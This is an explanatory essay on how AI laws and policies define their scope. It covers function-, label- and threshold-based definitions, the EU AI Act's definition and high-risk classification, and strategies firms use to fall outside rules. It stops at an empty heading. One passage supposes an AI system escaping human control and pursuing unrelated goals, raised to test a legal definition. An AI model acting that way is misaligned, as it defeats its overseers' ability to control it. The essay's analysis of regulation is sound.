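# Function-based and label-based definitions in AI safety rules

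## What a definition decides, and three ways to write one

Laws on artificial intelligence attach duties to some systems but not others, as do AI companies' own safety policies and the conditions that governments set when they buy software. A definition determines which systems are covered. It is usually a short passage near the front of the text that begins "'covered model' means" or "'high-risk system' means". The duties that follow, such as testing before release or reporting accidents to a regulator, apply only to products that meet the definition, so a product outside it is exempt from them, however much harm it could do.

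Lawyers call a regulation's reach its scope of application. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides this into what the regulation covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when it takes effect. For AI, most of the difficulty is in defining what the regulation covers, because people use "AI" for game-playing programs, diagnostic tools and software that writes text, which carry very different risks.

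The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that nobody can enforce or obey a rule without some way to tell which products it covers. Companies that are unsure either spend money on duties they do not owe or break the rule by accident. Sometimes an unclear definition stops the work altogether. In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems, and O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* how it got stuck on what that phrase meant. One city agency objected that the definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. After eighteen months the task force had given up examining how the city used such systems and was trying only to say which ones deserved oversight.

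### Function, label, threshold

Shortlist is a hypothetical product that a small software company sells to employers. It scores and ranks job applications. Recruiters rarely look past the top twenty.

A function-based definition covers a system because of what it does, what it can do or what people actually use it for. One example is "software that scores or ranks job applicants for an employer." Shortlist meets this definition as long as it scores or ranks applicants, however the company labels it.

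A label-based definition depends on a name, a marketing claim or the company's own description, such as "any product that its provider offers as an automated hiring tool". The company can quickly take Shortlist out of scope by relabelling it. It renames the product a document organiser and adds a line to the terms of use saying that customers should not select staff with it, while recruiters keep using it as before. Self-classification, where the company itself decides whether the definition covers it, creates a similar problem. Even a well-drafted functional definition works much like a label if only the maker ever applies it.

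A threshold uses a number as a proxy for risk. The rule might cover only hiring software from companies with more than €50 million in yearly revenue, or software built on a model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Shortlist's maker earns too little to be covered by the revenue threshold, though Shortlist's scores may decide as many applications as a larger rival's. A company is threshold-hugging when it designs or measures its product so that it falls just on the unregulated side.

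In practice, texts mix these kinds of definition. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, for example, combine a compute figure with a description of what the model can generate, such as language.

### Models, systems and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a particular arrangement. Training a model means adjusting those numbers. An AI system is a working product built around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

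The line between a model and a system is less firm than the example suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which described a model only as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface.

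Companies have already argued over where the boundary lies. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of data derived from people's faces. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues concede that differences in privacy law were the main cause of that split, so the case is a useful example of the ambiguity but weak evidence that the ambiguity affected where Clearview could operate.

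Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips gives the total for a model trained for a week.

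Most of that total goes into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of general data. Fine-tuning is further training on something narrower, such as a collection of radiological images. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Both use little compute but can make a large difference. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, while improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. A rule that relies on a compute figure therefore has to define which training counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because other developers often fine-tune the same model many times and re-measuring each time is impractical. A recital in the EU's 2024 AI Act includes fine-tuning in the total.

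"Fine-tuning" also needs a definition. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) sort 48 ways of adapting a model and note that writers use "fine-tuning" for updating every parameter, updating some layers and training a small add-on. Under the AI Act, someone who fine-tunes another party's model can, depending on context, take on a provider's duties, yet the Act has no technical definition of the term. Afdideh and colleagues also report an argument by the scholars Hacker and Holweg against measuring modifications by compute, because some techniques substantially change a model's behaviour with almost no compute by editing its stored knowledge or steering its internal activity.

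### Two tests and three responses

Most of the weaknesses in a definition show up when one asks whether a party can change its classification without changing what the system does, and whether an outsider can check that classification. Heim and Koessler apply similar criteria to training compute. They list as advantages that it is hard to circumvent and that outsiders, such as the firms that supply the computing power, can verify it without disclosing trade secrets.

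Under a label-based definition, a company can reclassify itself at will by changing how it describes its product. Anyone can check the label by reading the product page, but this confirms only what the company chose to write there. Under a function-based definition, Shortlist's maker cannot leave the category by renaming anything, but an outsider needs access to the product or an employer's records to confirm that it ranks applicants. A numerical definition falls somewhere between the two, and much depends on who holds the measurements.

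A company that wants to avoid a rule can change how it describes its product, change the product without reducing the risk, or change the product in a way that reduces the risk. For example, Shortlist's maker could rename the software, replace the underlying model with a smaller one distilled from it that ranks the same people in the same order, or remove the scores and show recruiters every application in order of arrival. Any of these changes may take the product out of scope. The first two defeat the rule's purpose, but removing the scores achieves it, even though the company then has no obligations under the rule.

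*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives examples of the two defeats. In a hypothetical case, a firm presents a system for schools as a general-purpose model with education among its many uses, because the AI Act places heavier duties on high-risk educational systems than on general-purpose models. The system's use in the classroom stays the same. The other example is real. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which changed the product but arguably not the hazard, since the resulting crops had similar qualities but did not technically count as genetically modified.

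A smaller training run is harder to classify. Heim and Koessler expected it to lower the risk in most cases, because for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute yields a less capable model. The qualification matters more now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and researchers have distilled highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Developers therefore have more ways to stay under a compute threshold and keep the ability. Whether the ability fell along with the compute is a question about function, and answering it requires testing the model.

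### The case for names and numbers

Labels and thresholds still have advantages, which legal theory described long before anyone wrote rules for AI. In law, a rule fixes its content in advance, as a speed limit does, while a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" leaves much of its content for a court to decide afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content before anyone acts. Standards cost more afterwards, both for the people who must work out what the law requires and for the judge who applies it to their conduct. When people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only later.

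A compute threshold does well on this account. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, then budget for the duties or drop the project, and the regulator has only one number to verify. A name takes even less work to apply. The savings grow with the number of parties that face the same question, so the argument is strong for thousands of employers buying hiring software and weaker for the few companies that train the most advanced models, where examining each case may be affordable. A threshold also loses some of its advantage if lawmakers must keep revising it as the technology changes, because each revision adds to the cost of writing the rule.

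Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one definition of each sort. It described "dual-use foundation models" broadly, as models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. For its reporting duties, it also set a compute threshold, which was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The Institute for Law & AI observes that developers could just check the threshold, whereas the broad description required subjective judgement. But the threshold tracked risk only indirectly, since compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. Measures also tend to become less reliable once people start aiming at them, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

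The argument for standards is that drafters fail to foresee some of the systems a definition should cover. O'Shaughnessy notes that an influential OECD definition described machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That arguably left out systems that generate text and pictures, and a later EU draft had to add "content". A definition can also leave out important systems by covering only the newest technology. In 2020, British regulators used an algorithm to determine school grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The dispute over its bias and transparency ended with senior civil servants resigning, yet a definition limited to complex modern AI would not have covered the algorithm, because it used decades-old statistical methods. O'Shaughnessy proposes that legislators write broad definitions and agencies add precise ones that they can update.

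A functional definition can be a rule rather than a standard. "Software that ranks job applicants" describes a function, and its content is as fixed in advance as that of any rule. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how simple or complex the law is. A drafter can therefore describe a function in detail beforehand and keep a good part of the predictability that people usually credit to numbers.

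### Defining by risk instead of by "AI"

Schuett lists requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive, covering things that need no regulation, or under-inclusive, missing things that do. It must also be precise and understandable. It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett derives these requirements from EU and US law and from good legislative practice, then uses them to test existing definitions of "AI" and three alternatives, which define systems by how developers make them, what people use them for, or what they can do. "Yes" in the table means that a definition meets the requirement.

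| Requirement | Legal origin | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Proportionality | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
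| Practicable | Good legislative practice | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Good legislative practice | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett, who calls the grades subjective, concludes that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to set the scope of a regulation. They should start from the risk they want to reduce and define its main causes. Schuett rejects the objection that courts cope with vague words all the time, arguing that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is among the vaguest terms, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did use the term, but Schuett considers it an "empty shell" there because the substance was in annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses.

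Every kind of definition in the table misses cases it should catch. Schuett therefore suggests combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that serve law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (training on examples that already carry the right answer). Combining elements reduces over-inclusiveness, but it also adds a way to escape the rule, because a vendor who switches to another training method is no longer covered, even if the police keep scanning the same faces. The table's "yes" for the practicability of definitions based on applications is also somewhat doubtful. Whoever sells or runs a system can easily find out how people use it, but this is often much harder for a regulator.

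### Avoision

None of the six requirements deals directly with a company that is trying to fall outside the definition. Yew and colleagues study avoision by such companies. The word blends "avoidance" and "evasion" and means conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The AI Act gives firms a financial motive to look for a lawful way out. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, while fines for open violation run to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Yew and colleagues catalogue only strategies that comply with the Act's wording, run against its intent and make economic sense.

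They arrange the strategies in three tiers, according to the part of the law that a firm aims at:

- **Scope.** The firm argues that the Act does not reach its product at all. It might put a layer of conventional rule-based software on top of an AI system and call the result ordinary software, which the authors name "reverse AI washing".
- **Exemptions.** The product is within reach, but the firm claims a carve-out, for example by organising commercial work as scientific research or by releasing a model as open source in a form that hardly anyone can use.
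- **Categories.** The firm accepts that the Act applies and seeks a lighter class within it. The school system presented as a general-purpose model belongs here, as does a model distilled to fall below a compute line.

Each of the three responses to a rule can fall into different tiers, because a firm can pursue any of them with words alone or with engineering. A firm that claims an exemption for real, shared research does not defeat the rule.

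Most of the AI Act cases in the paper are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under such a new law, so they support their scenarios with a few current observations and with analogies from other fields, such as the seed producers. The analogies show that firms do behave this way when a definition lets them, but not how often AI companies will do so or whether the courts, which had not yet interpreted the Act, will accept it. One of the paper's precedents suggests some resistance from courts. When Google faced a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that the law did not apply because the relevant conduct took place in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

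## Rules that name a technology

Some rules set their scope by naming a kind of technology. For example, a city may ban police from using facial recognition, or a legislature may regulate "AI systems" and then have to define them. The best-known such definition is Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Software that does not meet it falls outside the Act's rules on AI systems, including its bans.

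The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the article into seven elements. The European Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final version on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

| Wording of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | Software it leaves out |
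|---|---|---|
| "machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | None |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Produces an output that no person controls or exactly specifies | Tools that people work entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Can learn while in use, but need not | None |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that the developer coded, or that behaviour reveals | Very little |
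| "infers ... how to generate outputs" | Developers built it with machine learning, or with logic- and knowledge-based methods | Simpler traditional software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Affects objects, data flows or other software | Very little |

The requirement of autonomy is easy to meet. A system that needs a person to type in the data still counts as autonomous if it works out the result by itself. The legal scholar Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that displays a photograph of a dog. The user only asks for the photograph, and the computer sets the colour of some two million pixels.

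Weitzel has a different worry about objectives. If implicit objectives are those that the explicit objective implies, an AI system that escaped human control and pursued unrelated goals would no longer meet the definition, just when the law mattered most. The Commission mostly avoids this problem by accepting that implicit objectives can arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

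### Why "infers" carries the weight

That leaves "infers" as the word that separates AI from other software. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, calls the capacity to infer a key characteristic of AI systems. It contrasts them with "simpler traditional software" and with systems that run on rules written only by people.

The Commission applies the word "infer" mainly to how developers built a program, whereas in ordinary speech it describes something a program might do while in use. For a program to qualify, its developers must have used machine learning, in which a system learns from data, or a logic- or knowledge-based approach, in which it reasons from facts and rules that experts encoded. The test therefore depends largely on technique, even though the word looks functional.

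Suppose a manager set Shortlist, the hypothetical hiring software, to give applicants five points for a degree and three for each year of experience. A rival product learned its point values from records of past hires. Although both rank the same people for the same employers, perhaps in the same order, the rival is an AI system and Shortlist probably is not.

The Commission describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition. The first is tools that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, such as a machine-learned approximation inside a physics-based weather simulation. The second is basic data processing, which includes database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. The third is classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula. The fourth is simple predictors, such as one that forecasts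 tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

The boundaries of these groups are unclear. The Commission lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations of knowledge-based AI, but also gives a database that sorts and filters as an example of non-AI software. It classes early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, then mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to distinguish the two.

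Regression, a standard statistical method for estimating one quantity from others, is a more serious problem. The passage on mathematical methods mentions linear and logistic regression, and its wording could exempt either regression itself or only tools that speed it up. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, interprets it as exempting regression itself. A bank that scored loan applicants by logistic regression could then fall outside the Act, even though the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If only the tools are exempt, the bank is covered, because fitting a regression to past loans is a form of supervised learning. The Commission also treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. The algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 used decades-old statistics, so there would have been a fair case for exempting it on that basis.

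Technology's Legal Edge objects that the guidelines sort software by technique when they should look at function. A single unit in a neural network multiplies and adds much as a linear regression does, so the guidelines create a "cliff edge" between methods that can have similar effects. The criticism is mostly right, though the guidelines do have one functional test, which exempts simple predictors because of their weak performance, even where the technique is technically machine learning. But weak performance does not make a system harmless. A lender could turn away thousands of people using a trivial predictor that assigns every applicant the average default rate of their postcode.

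The blog proposes regulating systems by how adaptable and autonomous they are, an idea it takes from a 2022 British government proposal. This approach has a similar gap, because a fixed formula that ranks applicants for a recruiter to review scores low on both.

The law firm Linklaters also finds the guidelines opaque but doubts that this matters much in practice. The Act's main duties fall on a few narrow categories of use, and the technology these need will often be AI under any definition. The Commission likewise says that most AI systems will have no duties under the Act. This argument is good for video games and office software but weaker for hiring and credit, where a simple formula can be enough and the definition may be all that keeps the high-risk rules from applying.

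### Definitions in other countries

Weitzel collected one hundred laws, strategies and international agreements from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and coded the wording of each definition by hand. Weitzel found the documents through sources including news reports, policy trackers and law firms' alerts, and does not present the collection as complete. Autonomy or decision-making was the most common element, appearing in 54 documents. Learning or adapting appeared in 46, imitation of human abilities in 36 and inference in 31. Only 17 mentioned a specific method, such as neural networks.

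Weitzel concludes that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a sundial. A sundial is "engineered" because someone designed it on scientific principles, and it arguably performs inference because it turns the angle of the sun into a new statement about the time. The example shows how little some of these words exclude when nobody defines them, but it depends on reading them as broadly as possible. The EU definition, as the Commission reads it, would not cover a sundial because it isn't built with machine learning or encoded knowledge.

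The abstract also reports that a third of jurisdictions do not define AI, a figure based on 32 of the 100 documents. Several of these are declarations or national strategies, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where a missing definition matters little. Weitzel notes that some binding laws lack one too.

Another of Weitzel's arguments goes too far. Under Recital 12, inference goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel calls this incoherent because Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine, given enough steps, can carry out any computation. But programs made of the same simple steps can still differ in where their rules came from, and the Commission relies on that difference. Weitzel draws a similar distinction in proposing that laws aimed at powerful models should refer to machine learning instead of inference, even though such laws would miss systems built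 on logic.

Much of the wording is inherited. In a 2026 handbook for legislators, Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, traces nearly all legal definitions of AI to four lineages:

- "Artificial intelligence", from a US defence spending act for 2019, which other American laws and bills often adopt by reference.
- "AI system", from the OECD, which describes what a system can do and how independently it does it. The EU definition belongs here.
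- "Automated decision system", from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, which looks at the effect on decisions whatever the technology.
- "General-purpose AI", from the EU AI Act and later texts, for models with many possible uses.

After ChatGPT's release in 2022, the OECD had to add "content" to its definition, but Aspen Digital observes that the technology-neutral definition of automated decision systems needed no update. The comparison favours definitions by effect, though only for laws about decisions, since that definition would not help a law about fake videos. Aspen Digital also finds that companion terms such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" often do more than the definition to set a law's scope.

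### Adding a person

Yew and colleagues, who catalogued ways for firms to avoid the AI Act, suggest that a firm could add a "human veneer" to its system. The model only provides advice, and a person passes it on or acts on it. The firm then argues that its system runs partly on people and has no real autonomy. Yew and colleagues warn that adding a person may not make anyone safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on such advice.

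The argument probably fails for a product like Shortlist. The Commission excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control, and it counts software that produces a recommendation on its own as sufficiently independent. It gives the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for people to evaluate.

The firm's best argument rests on Recital 12, which describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement "and" some capability to operate without human intervention. A tool that can do nothing until a recruiter acts arguably lacks that capability. A court is free to disagree with the Commission on this point. However, this reading would give the word "recommendations" in Article 3(1) almost no purpose, since a recommendation always leaves the action to someone else.

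The firm has a better argument if a person outside the EU handles the system's output before it reaches the EU. The Act covers foreign providers when people in the EU use their system's output. Suppose that Shortlist runs abroad, and a recruiter there reads its ranking and sends ten names to an employer in Lyon. The firm can accept that Shortlist is an AI system and still argue that the employer is using the recruiter's judgement. Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention, but Yew and colleagues point out that the firm can still dispute whose output it is. If the recruiter copies the top ten names, the list is effectively Shortlist's output. If the recruiter has read every application, the firm's claim is much stronger. An outsider would struggle to find out which the recruiter did.

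### Adding hand-written rules

The other wrapper is conventional software. Yew and colleagues describe one model that prepares data for hand-written rules, and another that generates material in advance for an ordinary keyword search to retrieve. For instance, a model might read each application and mark it strong, medium or weak, and a hand-written rule would then put the strong ones on top.

The text does not exempt this system. Recital 12 exempts systems whose rules come "solely" from people. The Commission limits basic data processing to software with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its life, so a model used only before the product went on sale still counts.

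The strongest contrary reading depends on the word "system", which none of the documents in Weitzel's survey defines. One firm might train a model on past hires and publish a table of how much each qualification is worth. A second firm's staff might then type those numbers into a points scheme and sell it. The product contains no model and only adds up points, so the second firm could argue that the system is the program it sells and that people wrote all of it. A regulator could answer that the staff copied the rules and did not define them. But an inspector who examined the program would see a list of numbers and could not tell whether a manager or a model had chosen them.

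If the Commission's exemption covers regression, a firm could replace its model with a simple regression that ranks people in nearly the same order. This would be cheaper and legally safer than using a wrapper.

### Veritone Track

In the United States, a company has sold a product that does much of what facial recognition does, but by other means. No federal law regulates facial recognition, but at least a dozen states limit its use, according to Marketplace (2025). Montana and Maine sharply restrict when police may use it, and San Francisco and Oakland ban it almost completely.

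Track, a tool from the video analytics company Veritone, finds people in footage without analysing their faces. *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that users search by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, and that Track can then assemble a timeline of one person's movements across different cameras and places. At the time, it worked only on recorded video and had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024. Users could not search by skin colour, although the company said the algorithm used skin tone to tell people apart.

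Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the vision behind Track began with the question of what to do "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Steelberg also pointed out that the tool works when a face is hidden, and hoped it would clear innocent people as well as catch guilty ones. Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, called Track a "culling tool" that helps investigators find the important parts of a video faster, and denied that it was for general surveillance.

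The American Civil Liberties Union disagreed. Its lawyer Nathan Wessler argued that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter looks the same to the software every day, so following that person across many recordings is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". Wessler also said that "biometric data", the term many of these laws use, lacks a clear definition. The term generally covers lasting features such as faces, gait and fingerprints, so it excludes clothing, and body size is a borderline case.

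The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organisation, wrote that Track evades most of these laws because it does not use biometric data. Marketplace said that some police had turned to Track because of the state limits, but MIT Technology Review, whose reporting Marketplace was summarising, had found it unclear whether anyone was using Track where facial recognition is banned. The case is therefore good evidence that a vendor designed a product around the wording of these laws, but weaker evidence that police have used it to get around them.

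### Banning a technique or an effect

Track differs from face recognition in more than name. It loses a person who changes clothes, and following someone through footage does not by itself reveal their name. Whether it defeats the purpose of a ban depends on whether lawmakers were worried about errors in matching faces, police identifying strangers, or police following people. The table compares three simplified bans on police software. "Yes" means the ban applies.

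| What the police do | Ban on facial recognition | Ban on using biometric data | Ban on identifying strangers or following a person across recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a face in a video to a database of photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow someone across cameras by gait | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow someone across cameras by coat and backpack | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Search one recording for anyone in a red coat | No | Probably not | No |
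| Unlock an officer's own phone by face | Yes, without an exception | Yes, without an exception | No |

The ban on an effect fits the worry about surveillance better, and a vendor cannot avoid it by switching to another feature of the body. It also stays relevant longer as technology changes. Weitzel gives the example of a law against abusive images that names generative adversarial networks, the common way to generate images in 2018. By 2024 most image generators used a different method, diffusion, so the law would not have covered them, even if no one had been trying to avoid it.

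A ban on following people is harder to enforce than a ban on face recognition software. A city can check whether its police have bought face recognition software by reading the contract. But Track can both search a single video and follow a person for weeks, so the city would have to examine officers' searches to check whether they had followed anyone. The ban would also stop police from tracing a missing child through station cameras unless lawmakers added an exception.

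Weitzel advises lawmakers to decide whether they would rather cover too much or too little, and to define autonomous weapons broadly and telemarketing narrowly. For police surveillance, a law could ban the effect and list facial recognition as one way of producing it. Officers would then know that the ban covers face-matching tools, and vendors could not avoid it by producing the same effect without using faces.

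## Rules that follow the maker's stated purpose

A law can also depend on what a product is for, regardless of its technology. This suits AI, because people can use the same model for harmless and dangerous purposes. But it is hard to decide whose account of the purpose counts. Many laws start with the maker, which knows the product best and has to plan for the rules before anyone buys it.

The EU's AI Act takes this approach. Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A provider is whoever develops or commissions a system and releases it under their own name.

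Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose can make it high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if EU product law requires an outside body to check the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services such as credit. Only specific uses within each area count, so software for schools is not automatically high-risk. Providers may sell high-risk systems, but they must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

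The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these provisions, though they do not bind the courts. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Under the draft, the provider classifies its system before releasing it, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If the intended purpose does not include a use in Annex III, the system is not high-risk under Article 6(2).

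### One model, sold in different ways

Suppose a company has a model that comments on pupils' essays and marks them out of twenty. If the company sells it to schools for marking final exams, the model is high-risk, because Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes. The same model is not high-risk if the company sells it as a tutor for practice essays, even though pupils get the same comments and marks. The European Commission separates assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification from assessment that only helps pupils learn. It would still treat a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers used its end-of-unit reports to help decide final grades.

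The company could also sell the model as a general assistant, as Yew and colleagues imagined. The Commission's draft would close much of this loophole. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and may struggle to disclaim those uses.

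| How the company presents the model | What a school does with it | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Exam grader | Marks final exams | High-risk; the company has the provider's duties |
| Tutor for practice essays | Gives pupils feedback | Not high-risk |
| General assistant, with no consistent exclusion of grading | Anything | High-risk; the company has the duties |
| General assistant, with grading excluded in the terms but shown in advertisements | Anything | High-risk; the company has the duties |
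| General assistant, with grading clearly excluded everywhere | Marks final exams | High-risk; the school probably takes on the duties |

A provider could challenge the Commission's approach to general assistants. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. Failing to mention exams arguably doesn't amount to intending the product to be used for them. The Commission could answer that a provider that offers its product for every task has specified every task. This would be more convincing against a provider that advertises to schools than against one that has never mentioned them.

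### The Article 6(3) filter

A provider can also accept that Annex III lists its system's purpose and still conclude that the system is not high-risk. Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter, allows this if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the table are about education and come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Example that qualifies | What would go too far |
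|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Averaging a pupil's weighted marks | Scoring or ranking the material behind a decision |
| Improving finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging a sudden change in a teacher's grading | Changing a decision without proper human review |
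| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing and translating applicants' documents | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The provider does not have to show separately that the system is safe. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain once a condition applies, but it wants all four conditions interpreted narrowly and says an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider cannot qualify just by requiring a person to approve each result. It also cannot divide an exam grader into several small modules and claim an exemption for each, because the Commission would assess them together.

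The filter is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Hiring software such as Shortlist therefore can't use the filter, and the exam grader almost certainly can't either. This exclusion is the most functional part of Article 6(3) because it depends on what the system does with people's data, although the Commission still considers the purpose of the processing.

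It is not entirely clear what counts as profiling. The Commission says that software that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that tracks each teacher's grading over time and flags unusual marks comes close to evaluating the teachers, but the draft lists it as exempt without discussing profiling.

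The provider applies the filter itself. It has to write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The authorities can examine the system, order the provider to comply and fine it if it misclassified the system to evade the rules. Yew and colleagues note that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and others have criticised the reliance on self-assessment. The criticism is strongest where the authorities have little reason to examine a system, because a wrongly classified system also lacks the paperwork that might have revealed a problem.

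### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It kept the registration of systems that use the filter, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but providers no longer have to list the countries where they offer the system or summarise why they consider it not high-risk. The entry still names the condition that the provider relies on, so a parent or a rival company can see that the provider has claimed an exemption, but they need an authority's help to find out whether the argument is sound.

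The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, there will be no enforcement record showing how authorities treat doubtful self-classifications.

The same amendments rely less on the provider's stated purpose when they define a safety component. A component now counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. For example, an AI that times a lift's doors is a safety component if a fault could injure a passenger, even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience feature.

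The EU ban on "nudification" software, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026), also combines purpose with effect. It prohibits providers from releasing AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without major technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions, so calling the software a photo editor does not exempt it. To enforce the ban, an authority has to test what the system can produce and judge the provider's safeguards.

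### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a distributor, customer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition could apply to a school that marks exams with a general-purpose AI assistant.

It is not clear how much the school must do to change the assistant's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider intends, so it seems odd that a customer could change it just by using the assistant differently. A school that adopts the assistant for all its final exams has plausibly given it a new purpose. The case is weaker if one teacher pastes in a few essays. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according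 to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

When the duties move, the original company stops being the provider of that system. It must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, and the 2026 amendments added fines for refusing. But it does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Even if the school ignores that exclusion, the company avoids both the high-risk duties and the obligation to help, and the school has to demonstrate the safety of a model it did not build.

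### When an update makes a new system

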